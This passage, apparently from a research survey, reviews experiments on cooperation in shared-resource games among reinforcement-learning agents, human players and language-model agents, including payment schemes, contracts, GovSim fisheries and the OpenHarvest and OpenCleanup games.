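Suppose a player in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game pays its partner η each time the partner cooperates. Cooperating lowers the partner's game payoff by 1, so η has to exceed 1 before the partner learns to cooperate more. If adding 1 to η raises the partner's chance of cooperating by an extra 0.2 at the next update, the payer gains 0.6, because cooperation is worth 3 to it. When the partner already cooperates half the time, the increase costs the payer 0.5 and is worthwhile. When the partner cooperates 80% of the time, the increase costs 0.8, and the payer learns to pay less even though the partner may be cooperating only because it is paid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the cost can drive payments toward zero too soon and that their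 agents look only one update ahead.

"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" proves that two agents using its method with exact calculations converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In 20 runs with the approximations that practical learning requires, pairs came close to mutual cooperation. The method also solved a game called Escape Room, in which one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that another can leave through a door and receive 10. Ordinary learners never earned a positive total in this game. When given an extra action for sending rewards, these learners succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

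In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one agent cleaned while the other ate nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Averaged over five runs, these pairs collected almost as many apples as a single controller trained to maximise the total, and more than inequity-averse pairs. The payer first learned to pay more for cleaning shots that removed waste than for shots that missed. Later it paid for misses too, probably because its partner had stopped missing. The classifier may similarly have lost its ability to detect free riding once free riders disappeared.

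The payer can also take most of the benefit. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their agent defected and paid the ordinary learner to cooperate. In that game, each player gets −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A payment just above 1 is therefore enough to make cooperating worthwhile. It leaves the cooperator barely better off than if both had defected, while the payer ends up with about −1. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such exploitation, and their agents cannot refuse a payment.

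In larger groups, paying a cleaner is itself a contribution to a public good, so each harvester has an incentive to leave it to the others. The users of Jylachitti Forest had the same problem paying their guards, so they made every household contribute.

### Contracts that change the equilibrium

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game, which is a rule for transferring rewards between agents. If every other agent accepts, the software applies the rule throughout the game. Otherwise, they play the original game. Agents under contract can still take any action, but none can avoid the payments the rule requires.

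Suppose two players of the 4, 3, 1, 0 game agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2 instead of 4, while cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, cooperating yields 2, while defecting yields 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is better in both cases, as it would be with any payment above 1. Both players should sign, because they expect 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it.

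Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If agents observe the whole state of the game and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every equilibrium that does not rest on empty threats gives the group its highest possible total return. This guarantee no longer holds if more than one agent can propose contracts. The proof also shows that the proposer can offer the others just what they would get by refusing and keep the rest. In the example, it could demand a fee of 2 for signing and end with 5, while the other player gets 1.

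In the experiments, the researchers set the form of each contract and let the agents choose the amount. The table lists the terms for three of the games.

| Game | Who pays | Who receives | Reason for payment | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | The picker | The other agents, equally | Picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 10 per apple |
| Clean Up | The other agents, equally | The cleaner | Removing waste | 0.2 per piece |
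| Public goods game | An agent that invests less than it could | The other agents, equally | The amount it withholds | 1.2 per unit |

Groups of two, four and eight agents played these games, as well as a Prisoner's Dilemma and a traffic game in which an ambulance can pay cars to let it through. The Harvest agents had no beam, so they could not remove rivals. With standard PPO, contracts worked well in the simple games but less well in Harvest and Clean Up, perhaps because agents settled on poor terms before they had learned to play under better ones. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had agents first practise under random contracts, then learn to propose and accept contracts.

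In nearly every setting, with five runs each, groups trained this way earned more than selfish learners or learners that could only give gifts. In the three complex games, they also matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the total reward, which struggled because the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the map has room for both and selfish learners did best.

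These contracts resemble the fines that some laboratory groups discussed and adopted for themselves. In both cases, the players agreed on the terms in advance and software collected the money. But an agent accepts any contract that it expects to leave it at least as well off as refusing would. People also care about fairness, as Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment suggests, and might well reject a contract that gives one person the whole gain.

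### Which of Ostrom's conditions the agents learn

Ostrom's design principles describe features that people had to create and maintain in long-lasting institutions. In these experiments, the researchers supplied most of those features.

| Ostrom's condition | Norm classifier | Taboos on berries | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Rules that suit the resource | Learned, sometimes badly | Supplied | Form supplied, amount learned |
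| Users can change the rules | Only until the classifier stops learning | No | One agent proposes, any agent can refuse |
| Monitoring | Supplied through colours | Supplied through colours | Supplied by the software |
| Graduated sanctions | Two stages, supplied | One fixed penalty | Payment rises with the number of offences |
| Ways to settle disputes | None | None | None |

The remaining conditions, that outside governments respect the users' rules and that local groups belong to larger ones, do not apply because each simulation contains a single group with no authority above it.

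In both norm experiments, agents learned to recognise offenders, hit them and avoid being hit themselves. With the classifier, they also learned what counts as an offence. They did not have to overcome second-order free riding, because punishing earned them a reward: an added α under the classifier, and a net 15 for hitting a marked agent under the taboos. Human groups often have to pay for enforcement or rely on people who will punish at a loss to themselves, whereas the agents' reward is taken from nobody under the classifier and comes automatically from the offender under the taboos.

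The penalty β also provides a form of accountability, since an agent loses reward if it fires when its classifier predicts that the group would not. It works rather like the rule against punishing high contributors in Ertan and colleagues' experiment, although groups adopted that rule by vote and the agents never had to agree on the penalty.

The two-stage penalty in Vinitsky and colleagues' games is only partly a graduated sanction. It becomes heavier when a second hit follows soon after the first, whatever the reason for either hit, whereas fines in the Japanese villages depended on the offence. An agent shot by two rivals competing with it for an apple therefore loses the same 10 points of reward as a persistent free rider.

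Monitoring differs most from the human cases. Villages need patrols because someone who cut wood at night looks like everyone else the next morning. An agent that has eaten without working can turn grey, so others nearby can identify it without patrolling. The test with private records limited what agents knew about past punishments but kept this colour change, so it does not show how well the norm would survive if offenders were hard to identify.

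At first, an agent's colour did not always show reliably whether it was free riding. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents could turn grey after eating even when the field was already almost all one colour and little was left to plant. They learned to recolour berries rapidly so that others would not take them for free riders. Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the rule so that agents keep their colour longer as one kind of berry takes over the field.

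## The same game played by people and by learning agents

In the norm experiments, agents could identify a free rider by its colour. People also behave differently when others can see what they do, and researchers at DeepMind tested whether learning agents do too. Groups of people and groups of agents played Clean Up, a game in which cleaning a river makes apples grow for everyone. *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reported the results, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presented them again with a more cautious interpretation. Such comparisons are uncommon because most experiments on shared environments have what *Beyond the matrix* (Hertz, Köster and colleagues) calls a lean design, with discrete actions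 and outcomes.

### Identifiable and anonymous groups

The researchers recruited 120 people, with an average age of 21.5, through the psychology department at University College London and divided them into 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions. Half the groups started with one condition and half with the other. Players received a fixed payment plus half a penny per apple.

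In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked alike, and each player saw only their own bar. In both conditions, a player could give up 4 points to fine another player 40.

The researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition. Each agent had its own network and learned from 100 million steps of play. The researchers then tested each population in 24 groups of five.

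| Group average per episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

When they were identifiable, people cleaned about 18% more and earned 25% more, while agents cleaned 41% more and earned 78% more. Both papers report these effects as F ratios, which compare the variation between conditions with the remaining variation. For cleaning, F was 199 for people and 1,091 for agents; for returns, it was 89 and 2,030. Leaving aside differences between groups, these ratios imply that identifiability explains about 39% of the variation in people's cleaning and 22% in their returns, compared with 78% and 87% for agents.

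The levels of return for people and agents are not comparable, because people's episodes had twice as many steps and their apples kept growing at higher levels of pollution. For people, apples grew at the full rate until pollution covered 30% of the river, and stopped growing at 60%. For agents, growth slowed from the first piece of waste and stopped at 32%.

The human players still faced a social dilemma. In episodes where all five cleaned for at least 76 steps, each ate about 372 apples on average, compared with about 110 where nobody cleaned that much. A free rider among four cleaners ate about 466, so players had a reason to defect out of greed. They had no reason to defect out of fear, because even a lone cleaner ate about 150, more than the 110 or so that players ate when nobody cleaned that much.

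Anonymity reduced cooperation, but people kept cleaning, so Hughes and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation. The anonymous groups earned 982 points, whereas five players who each ate 110 apples would collect about 550 between them.

### A reward for keeping up with the others

The agents earned the usual rewards from the game plus an intrinsic reward based on how much each had cleaned:

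−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. An agent's c rises by 1 on each step when it cleans and falls by 3% on each step when it doesn't. The weights α and β averaged about 2.7 and 0.18. The formula resembles inequity aversion, but it compares agents' work instead of their earnings.

The researchers interpret α as a dislike of having a worse reputation than one's peers, and β as a weaker dislike of being exploited by them. They base this on the theory of competitive altruism, according to which people compete to appear generous because others will then treat them better. Clean Up has no later stage in which a good reputation brings such benefits, so the researchers build the motive into the formula.

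Suppose four agents have a cleaning level of 5 and the fifth has a level of 0, so the average is 4. The fifth agent loses 2.7 × 4 = 10.8 on that step. If it cleans once, its level rises by 1 and the average by 0.2. The gap shrinks by 0.8, so its reward is 2.7 × 0.8 = 2.16 higher than if it had not cleaned. An apple gives a reward of only 1, so an agent this far behind does better to clean than to eat. For an agent that is already ahead, the same step of cleaning lowers its reward by 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.14.

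The formula does not reward cleaning in itself. If nobody cleans, nobody is behind, and the first agent to clean receives a small penalty for being ahead. Cleaning probably starts because agents act at random early in training, which leaves some behind others. The penalty for falling behind is about 15 times the penalty for getting ahead by the same amount, so the agents that clean least have a strong reason to catch up, and when they do, they raise the average for the rest. By the end of training, the added reward was small compared with the reward from apples, so Hughes and colleagues think it mainly helps agents discover cleaning.

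Anonymity weakens this incentive because it gives agents poor information about how much the others have cleaned. According to McKee and colleagues, an anonymous agent records the others' cleaning only when it happens within nine squares of it. Suppose the fifth agent in the example stays more than nine squares from the river. After 100 steps, its records of the others' cleaning have faded to about 5% of their old level, so the average it compares itself with has dropped from 4 to about 0.2. A single step of cleaning now puts it ahead, and any more lowers its reward.

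Hughes and colleagues instead write that they added substantial noise to the information. The penalty would then vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's own cleaning, which would make it harder to learn from. The two papers report identical results, so they seem to describe the same training runs. "Noise" may be a looser term for the missing information.

### Did people and agents take turns?

Groups could organise the cleaning by dividing the river into territories, with each player cleaning one part, or by taking turns going to the river. Both people and agents scored higher on turn-taking and lower on territoriality when they were identifiable. Groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

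Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than territories. A player among the apples who sees a cleaner return from the river can expect apple growth to slow soon, and so can learn when to go and clean. Agents exploring at random would discover territories only if several of them each stayed within a small area of their own, which is very unlikely. People do not start by moving at random, but many video games teach players to explore the whole map. The experiment did not test either explanation.

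The evidence for turn-taking is weaker for people than for agents. The turn-taking score, which depends on the order in which players enter the river, is 0 if one player makes every visit and 1 if all five go in strict rotation. If a player picked at random from the five made each visit, the expected score would be about 0.59. Identifiable agents scored 0.75, but identifiable people scored only 0.62. People's small rise from 0.58 may mean that they shared the visits more evenly, without following any particular order.

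The evidence against territories is better. When all five players visit the river, the territoriality score is 1 divided by the average number of players who use each square. People's scores therefore correspond to about 2.4 players per square when they were anonymous and 2.8 when they were identifiable. Some of this increase could come from players spending more time in the river, but the number should have fallen if they had divided the river among themselves.

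### How much the match proves

The researchers gave the agents a reason to keep up with one another's cleaning, then took away much of the information they needed to do so, so it is not surprising that the agents cleaned less. How they organised the cleaning was harder to predict, because the formula does not include place or order, and agents with other intrinsic rewards had sometimes divided the river by area. The experiment tests how the motive to keep up affects a group, but it cannot show where that motive comes from or whether people have it.

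The two papers draw different conclusions from the same data. McKee and colleagues write that the model "accurately predicts" when and where people clean. Hughes and colleagues also report that the model reproduces the effect of anonymity and people's preference for turn-taking over territories, but they add that other models might fit as well and that reputation may not be what motivates people in this game.

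Participants' reports give some support to the reputation explanation. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. But they may also have worried about fines, which are easier to aim at free riders when players are identifiable. The experiment had no condition without fines, so the two motives could not be separated.

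Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier models of cooperation in Clean Up would not predict the effect of anonymity. Inequity-averse agents, for example, respond to how rewards are distributed, not to who receives them. But this assumes that anonymous agents would still have accurate information about others' rewards. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted agents' view to the area around them, cooperation based on inequity aversion collapsed. So an inequity-averse model with equally poor information might also reproduce the human result.

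A much simpler model reproduces an effect of anonymity in another game. *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 154 students in China played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in pairs, with punishment as a third option. The median payoff per round was 0.40 for students who knew who their opponents were and −0.32 for those who did not. The researchers reproduced these results with simulated players that typically responded to the opponent's last move, differed from one another and dropped strategies that did badly.

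People and agents also arrived at their behaviour in different ways. Each agent trained for the equivalent of 100,000 episodes in only one condition. People played seven episodes in each condition, and their groups' earnings did not change significantly between the first episode and the last. They seem to have formed their response to being identifiable before the experiment. The experiment therefore supports the model as a description of how people behave once they have such habits, but not of how they acquire them.

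A harder test of a model is whether it predicts something its designers did not already know. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) proposes a way to test this and applies it to agents based on a language model. The researchers first add components to the agents, such as a personality or a prompt to consider what the other player is like, until the agents reproduce a known human result. They then keep the agents fixed and change the experiment. In one case, the agents punished selfish strangers less when nobody would find out, but many still punished them. Researchers can check this prediction with people. For Clean Up, a similar test would be to show the bars but give all the other players the same colour, or to remove the fines.

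### Predicting human conflict

DeepMind (2017) suggested testing policies on trained agents, but in Clean Up such a test would be misleading. Agents without an added motive usually leave the river dirty, whether or not they can recognise one another. The results would therefore suggest that people fail in both conditions, and that making contributions public would achieve nothing.

Simulations with selfish agents do not always underestimate how much people cooperate. In Janssen and colleagues' harvesting experiment, people who could neither talk to nor punish each other emptied the grid, much as selfish agents do in Harvest. But researchers need evidence from people to know when selfish agents behave as people would.

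The reputation reward corrects the prediction for Clean Up, but the researchers chose it knowing from earlier experiments that people cooperate less when they are anonymous. Even with it, the model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. In percentage terms, identifiability raised agents' returns about three times as much as people's. The comparison covers only cleaning and earnings, not how often people and agents fined each other, so it provides no evidence that the attacks in Gathering or Harvest resemble human aggression.

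### Identifiability as a form of monitoring

Monitoring deters free riding only if people can tell who did what. In the identifiable condition, bars showed each player's contributions and colours identified the player. Players got this information for free, whereas villages in Japan and Nepal had to find and pay guards.

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) reviews 134 effects from 117 papers and distinguishes between revealing who someone is and revealing what they do. It reports a correlation of 0.14 between being observed and helping others or contributing to a group. The correlation was 0.17 when observers learned both a person's identity and their behaviour, and almost the same when they learned the behaviour but knew the person only by something like an identification number. The colours in Clean Up similarly let players recognise one another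 within the game without revealing names. The effect seems to depend on whether others can attribute actions to the same individual over time, and studies with repeated decisions did find larger effects than those with a single decision.

The correlation was 0.25 in social dilemmas and 0.12 in games about dividing money. It was 0.17 in laboratories and 0.08 elsewhere, so the result from Clean Up may overstate what identifiability achieves in everyday life. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* describes an exception, a community programme in which publishing participants' names recruited more people than a modest payment did.

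According to that review, people cooperate more when others can identify them because they care about approval and because they are more willing to cooperate with someone they know more about. The second reason does not require anyone to punish. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, players who cooperated more earned more when opponents knew each other's identity, but not when opponents were anonymous. Players who punished more earned less in both conditions.

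Outside a laboratory, people can't see everything, so they also rely on what others tell them. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva model this by having agents in Harvest form opinions of the agents they see, then average those opinions with those of others within a set distance. If one agent has seen a neighbour overharvest and rates it −0.6, while two others nearby saw nothing and rate it 0, all three end up at −0.2. More agents then have a bad opinion of the offender, but it is weaker than the first agent's original opinion. Sharing opinions increased the harvest and made the agents more peaceful. As in Clean Up, reputation affected the agents' behaviour because the designer had made it part of their reward.

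## Language-model agents sharing a resource without institutions

Most learners in the earlier experiments began by moving at random, with no knowledge of their environment or rivals. Since 2024, researchers have also put agents built on large language models into similar situations. These models are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, very likely including accounts of Hardin's pasture and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent reads a description of its situation, usually writes out some reasoning and names an action. Its weights stay fixed during play, so it can retain what it learns only as text, in a record of past events or in notes it writes for itself to reread. If these agents also deplete a shared resource, blind trial and error cannot be the only cause of depletion.

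### A lake with 100 tons of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of this kind. Five copies of one model play fishers on a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The agents then see all five catches and discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

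The five agents can each take 10 tons every month, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If one agent takes 11 tons, the lake holds 98 the next month. That agent gains one ton and the group loses two, but the agent's share of that loss is 0.4 tons. If all five take 12 tons each month, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, which is less than the 60 tons they would take.

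Each model played 15 runs, five each in the fishery, a pasture and a polluted river, all with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other models never did, and most of them used up the resource in the first month.

The agents failed partly because they miscalculated how much they could sustainably take. When a model had to choose a catch without group discussion, it picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, and models that did better on such questions also kept the resource going longer. Piatti and colleagues then added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average. The researchers call the method universalization, after the moral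 question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gives agents a number they would otherwise have to work out, so it may have helped as much by sparing them the calculation as by prompting moral reasoning.

Discussion helped too. Among the four models with the highest survival rates, agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22% more. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable catch. Nothing enforced these limits, just as nothing enforced the promises that helped people in Ostrom's laboratory games. But the first discussion came after the first catch, which was too late for the models that emptied the lake immediately. The agreements were also fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

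### Newer models and different wording

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as in the original study. Among the newer models they added, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fishery for all 12 months, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. The researchers then replaced the fish with household trash that the agents had to remove, keeping the mathematics the same. Of the eleven models that played both versions, three passed every run with fish and eight passed every run with trash. With trash, the agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as housemates do with chores, which they never did with fish. The models seem to bring habits from their training text, and which habits they use seems to depend on how the problem is described.

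In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models on a similar lake. In the condition where agents could talk but not make binding rules, 72.5% of the 40 runs lasted all 12 rounds. The 2024 survival rates are not a fair comparison because they combine three settings. In the fishery alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had already lasted all 12 months. Rehm's test also required each agent to have 7 tons of food per round, and an agent dropped out for good if its catch and savings fell short. The group finished without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs.

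This requirement may have helped by suggesting a safe amount to catch. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups survived every run and caught an average of exactly 7 tons per agent per round. Mistral Large 3's groups underfished. They never took more than the lake could replace, yet on average fewer than two of the five agents were left at the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 exhausted the lake in every run, after fewer than three rounds on average.

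Models do even better when the rules reduce the gain from taking more. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw from a shared pool. Each earns 1 point for every unit it takes, but all four also share the value of whatever remains. Taking one more unit lowers an agent's own share of the remainder by 0.75, so the immediate gain is only 0.25. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini sustained the pool in all five runs. Only o4-mini often failed, sustaining it in two of five. Like o3, o4-mini reasons at length before answering, so that ability did not guarantee restraint. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier public goods experiments.

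The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication, using only Qwen3.5-35B. With a standard prompt to reason and then take the most useful action, groups lasted an average of 26.5% of the 12 rounds. With a prompt to predict what the others would do and respond to that, groups lasted 32%. According to Yuan and colleagues, an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. A third prompt instructed agents to work out whether one agent's harvest leaves less for the rest and, if so, to divide the resource into shares. Groups then lasted 85% of the rounds. But this prompt comes close to giving the agents the solution, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do without it.

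### Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules

In GovSim, agents harvest just by naming a number. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had language models play the two games that earlier researchers used for reinforcement learners, but the agents had to discover the rules.

In OpenCleanup, waste in the river comes in five colours and three shades. Agents have to lighten dark waste in stages before they can clear it, and each stage needs the right tool. An agent makes a tool by picking up two items in a particular order. Only seven of the 16 possible pairs work, and their effects change from one map to the next. In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and ripen over time. An apple's colour and ripeness determine how many points it gives and how fast a new one replaces it, but the agents are not told how. The instructions do include the rule that matters most for restraint,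 which is that a patch stripped of all its apples grows nothing for the rest of the trial.

The researchers tested eight models in teams of five copies of the same model. In each game, every team played on three maps, known as seeds, each with its own hidden rules. A team had five trials of up to 400 steps on each map, and the river or orchard was reset for each trial. The agents could not communicate or see one another's scores, and they were told that only their own points counted.

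At each step, an agent received a text description of its surroundings, a record of what it had discovered and its own notes. It then chose an action and could edit one note. After each trial, it summarized its notes as a short list of lessons for the next trial. An agent had at most 2,000 steps of experience on a map, whereas the deep Q-networks in the original Harvest experiment played about 1.5 million steps before their harvest began to recover.

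This was enough for the agents to learn a lot about the tools. Claude Opus 5.5's teams in OpenCleanup ate their first apple after 157 steps in the first trial, but after 47 on average in later trials. Nearly every model's returns rose from the first trial to the second, but several models' returns then declined.

### How the cleaning fell to fewer agents

Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning by

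effective number of cleaners = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²),

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste cleared. If all five do a fifth each, the result is 5. If two agents do half each, it is 2. The number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, which was still learning to make the tools.

A fall in the cleaning measure can result from either free riding or a sensible division of labour. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both their total cleaning and their returns high, which suggests specialisation. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free riding. The measure counts only waste that an agent clears completely, so an agent that lightens dark waste for others to clear seems to get no credit.

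The agents' notes show how free riding could seem like a strategy worth repeating. In one GPT-6 Luna team, an agent that never went near the river ate 39 apples in the second trial and noted that heading for the orchard "paid off". A teammate cleared 49 squares of waste in the same trial and ate nothing. Another agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Each agent saw only its own score, so a good harvest seemed to come from the agent's own harvesting, although it depended on someone else's cleaning.

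Notes do not fully explain behaviour, however. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to clean in the third trial but cleared no waste.

### How restraint gave way in the orchard

In OpenHarvest, most models ate all the apples early in every trial and did not improve with experience. Claude Opus 5.5 made them last much longer. Every team ate its last apple before the trial ended, but this alone does not prove overharvesting, since even a perfectly cooperative team should eat the remaining apples just before step 400, when they would otherwise go to waste.

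| Model | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Points per apple | Points per agent | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
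| Gemma 4 31B | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 | 13.6 |

The last column estimates how many apples each agent ate by dividing the points per agent by the points per apple. It suggests that Claude Opus 5.5's agents ate only about two more apples each per trial than the others. At least half of their lead in points came from picking apples at the right stage, so keeping the orchard alive longer brought a modest gain.

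Even this restraint weakened over later trials. After the first trial, one Claude Opus 5.5 agent saw that it and another agent had stripped a patch, and wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard lasted longest in the second trial, but from the third trial on, nearly all of these agents concluded that holding back did not benefit them. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do." The rivals were copies of the same model, but the agents' instructions did not mention this.

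Agents can learn from experience to give up restraint as well as to adopt it. In Janssen and colleagues' harvesting game, people who could neither talk nor punish also became faster at emptying their grid.

### One cooperator among four other models

Guo and colleagues then formed mixed teams in which Claude Opus 5.5 played alongside one agent each from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Sol.

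When different models shared a team in OpenCleanup, the Claude agent did a growing share of the cleaning while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The Claude agent wrote "D never cleans" about a free-riding teammate but kept cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. The Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most.

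In OpenHarvest, the mixed team stripped the orchard about as quickly as the weaker models' own teams did. The Claude agent stopped leaving apples unpicked so that the orchard could regrow, and its return fell to the other agents' level. It wrote in one note, "Apples held back mostly go to others." It could use a beam to send a rival back to a starting point for 12 steps, but it noted after one trial that hitting the worst offender once or twice had not stopped that rival.

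One cooperator can achieve more in the first game because the others can exploit its work but cannot undo it. Suppose that one agent's cleaning allows 40 apples to grow. The cleaner spends most of its time at the river and eats 4, while the other four agents eat 9 each. If it stops cleaning, no apples grow and everyone gets 0, so even the cleaner is better off than if nobody cleaned.

If four of the five agents in GovSim each catch 20 tons, as GPT-4o-mini's agents did in the replication, they take 80 of the lake's 100 tons. If the fifth agent takes a sustainable 10, the remaining 10 tons grow to 20, which the others can finish the next month. If it takes nothing, the remaining 20 tons grow only to 40, half of what the others want, so giving up its whole catch delays the collapse by a month. Its restraint can preserve a full lake only if the other four take no more than 50 tons in total, an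 average of 12.5 each.

Mixed groups in the replication fit this calculation. With one DeepSeek-V3 agent and four GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake lasted 1.3 months on average. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, it lasted all 12 months, because the GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons in the first month but cut back after the others objected. A restrained majority is not always enough, however. With four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the lake lasted only 3.7 months. A single agent with more power can do even greater damage. GPT-5's groups had survived every run, but none survived when Borah let one agent move last and take everything the others had left.

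A single cooperator can provide a public good only when one agent can do all the work. The Claude agent in the mixed team may have had more help than its share of the cleaning suggests. After one trial, it recorded that three of the other agents were lightening waste, which left the Claude agent to do the final clearing.

### Incentives, instructions and inherited rules

The reinforcement learners in Harvest may have depleted their apples partly because they failed to discover restraint through trial and error. That explanation is less likely for OpenHarvest, where every agent knew from the start that a bare patch would not regrow. Claude Opus 5.5's agents also tried restraint there, but abandoned it because they expected others to take what they left. Their reasoning matches the game's payoffs, which Guo and colleagues measured by telling some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the whole group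 and others to care only about their own score. An agent earned more by being selfish, no matter how many of its teammates cared about the group.

In the same test, five agents prompted to care about the group earned more each than five selfish ones, although the model and the game were the same. A few sentences in the prompt thus had an effect similar to that of the altruistic terms researchers added to reinforcement learners' rewards. Agents in the main experiment were told that only their own points counted, which was as much a design choice as a selfish reward function is.

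OpenHarvest also kept the growth rule that makes overharvesting so destructive in Harvest, and its agents likewise can't talk to each other. It therefore shows that depletion can still happen with a different kind of learner, a new reward scheme and new maps, but not how common such dilemmas are outside this family of games. GovSim is a more independent test because it has no map, no beam and a different growth rule. Its agents can talk, and in Rehm's version, newer models usually kept the fish from running out.

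Each game has only three maps, so the differences among the lower-scoring models in the table could easily be due to chance. The five trials on each map are not independent, because agents carry their lessons from one to the next. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these games, and the instructions for OpenCleanup use the name "Clean Up" for the world. Some of the models' behavior in that game may reflect published accounts of how earlier agents behaved.

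## Language-model agents under sanctions, reputation, mediation and contracts

In OpenHarvest, Claude Opus 5.5's agents stopped leaving apples to regrow because they expected the other agents to eat them. They could not make or enforce agreements. Other experiments give language-model agents ways to do this, mostly in games much simpler than OpenHarvest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, testing four kinds of mechanism on the same models and games.

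### Six models, four games and four mechanisms

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. They gave the actions neutral labels, so that a model was less likely to recognise a famous game and recite the usual answer. There were four games:

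- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players keeps 1 point or puts it into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. A contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own point.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2.
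- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect.

The models played each game once without any mechanism, and then under each of these:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. They see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
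- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of the players that the partner had met.
- **Mediation.** A player can let a mediator choose its action. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else has delegated.
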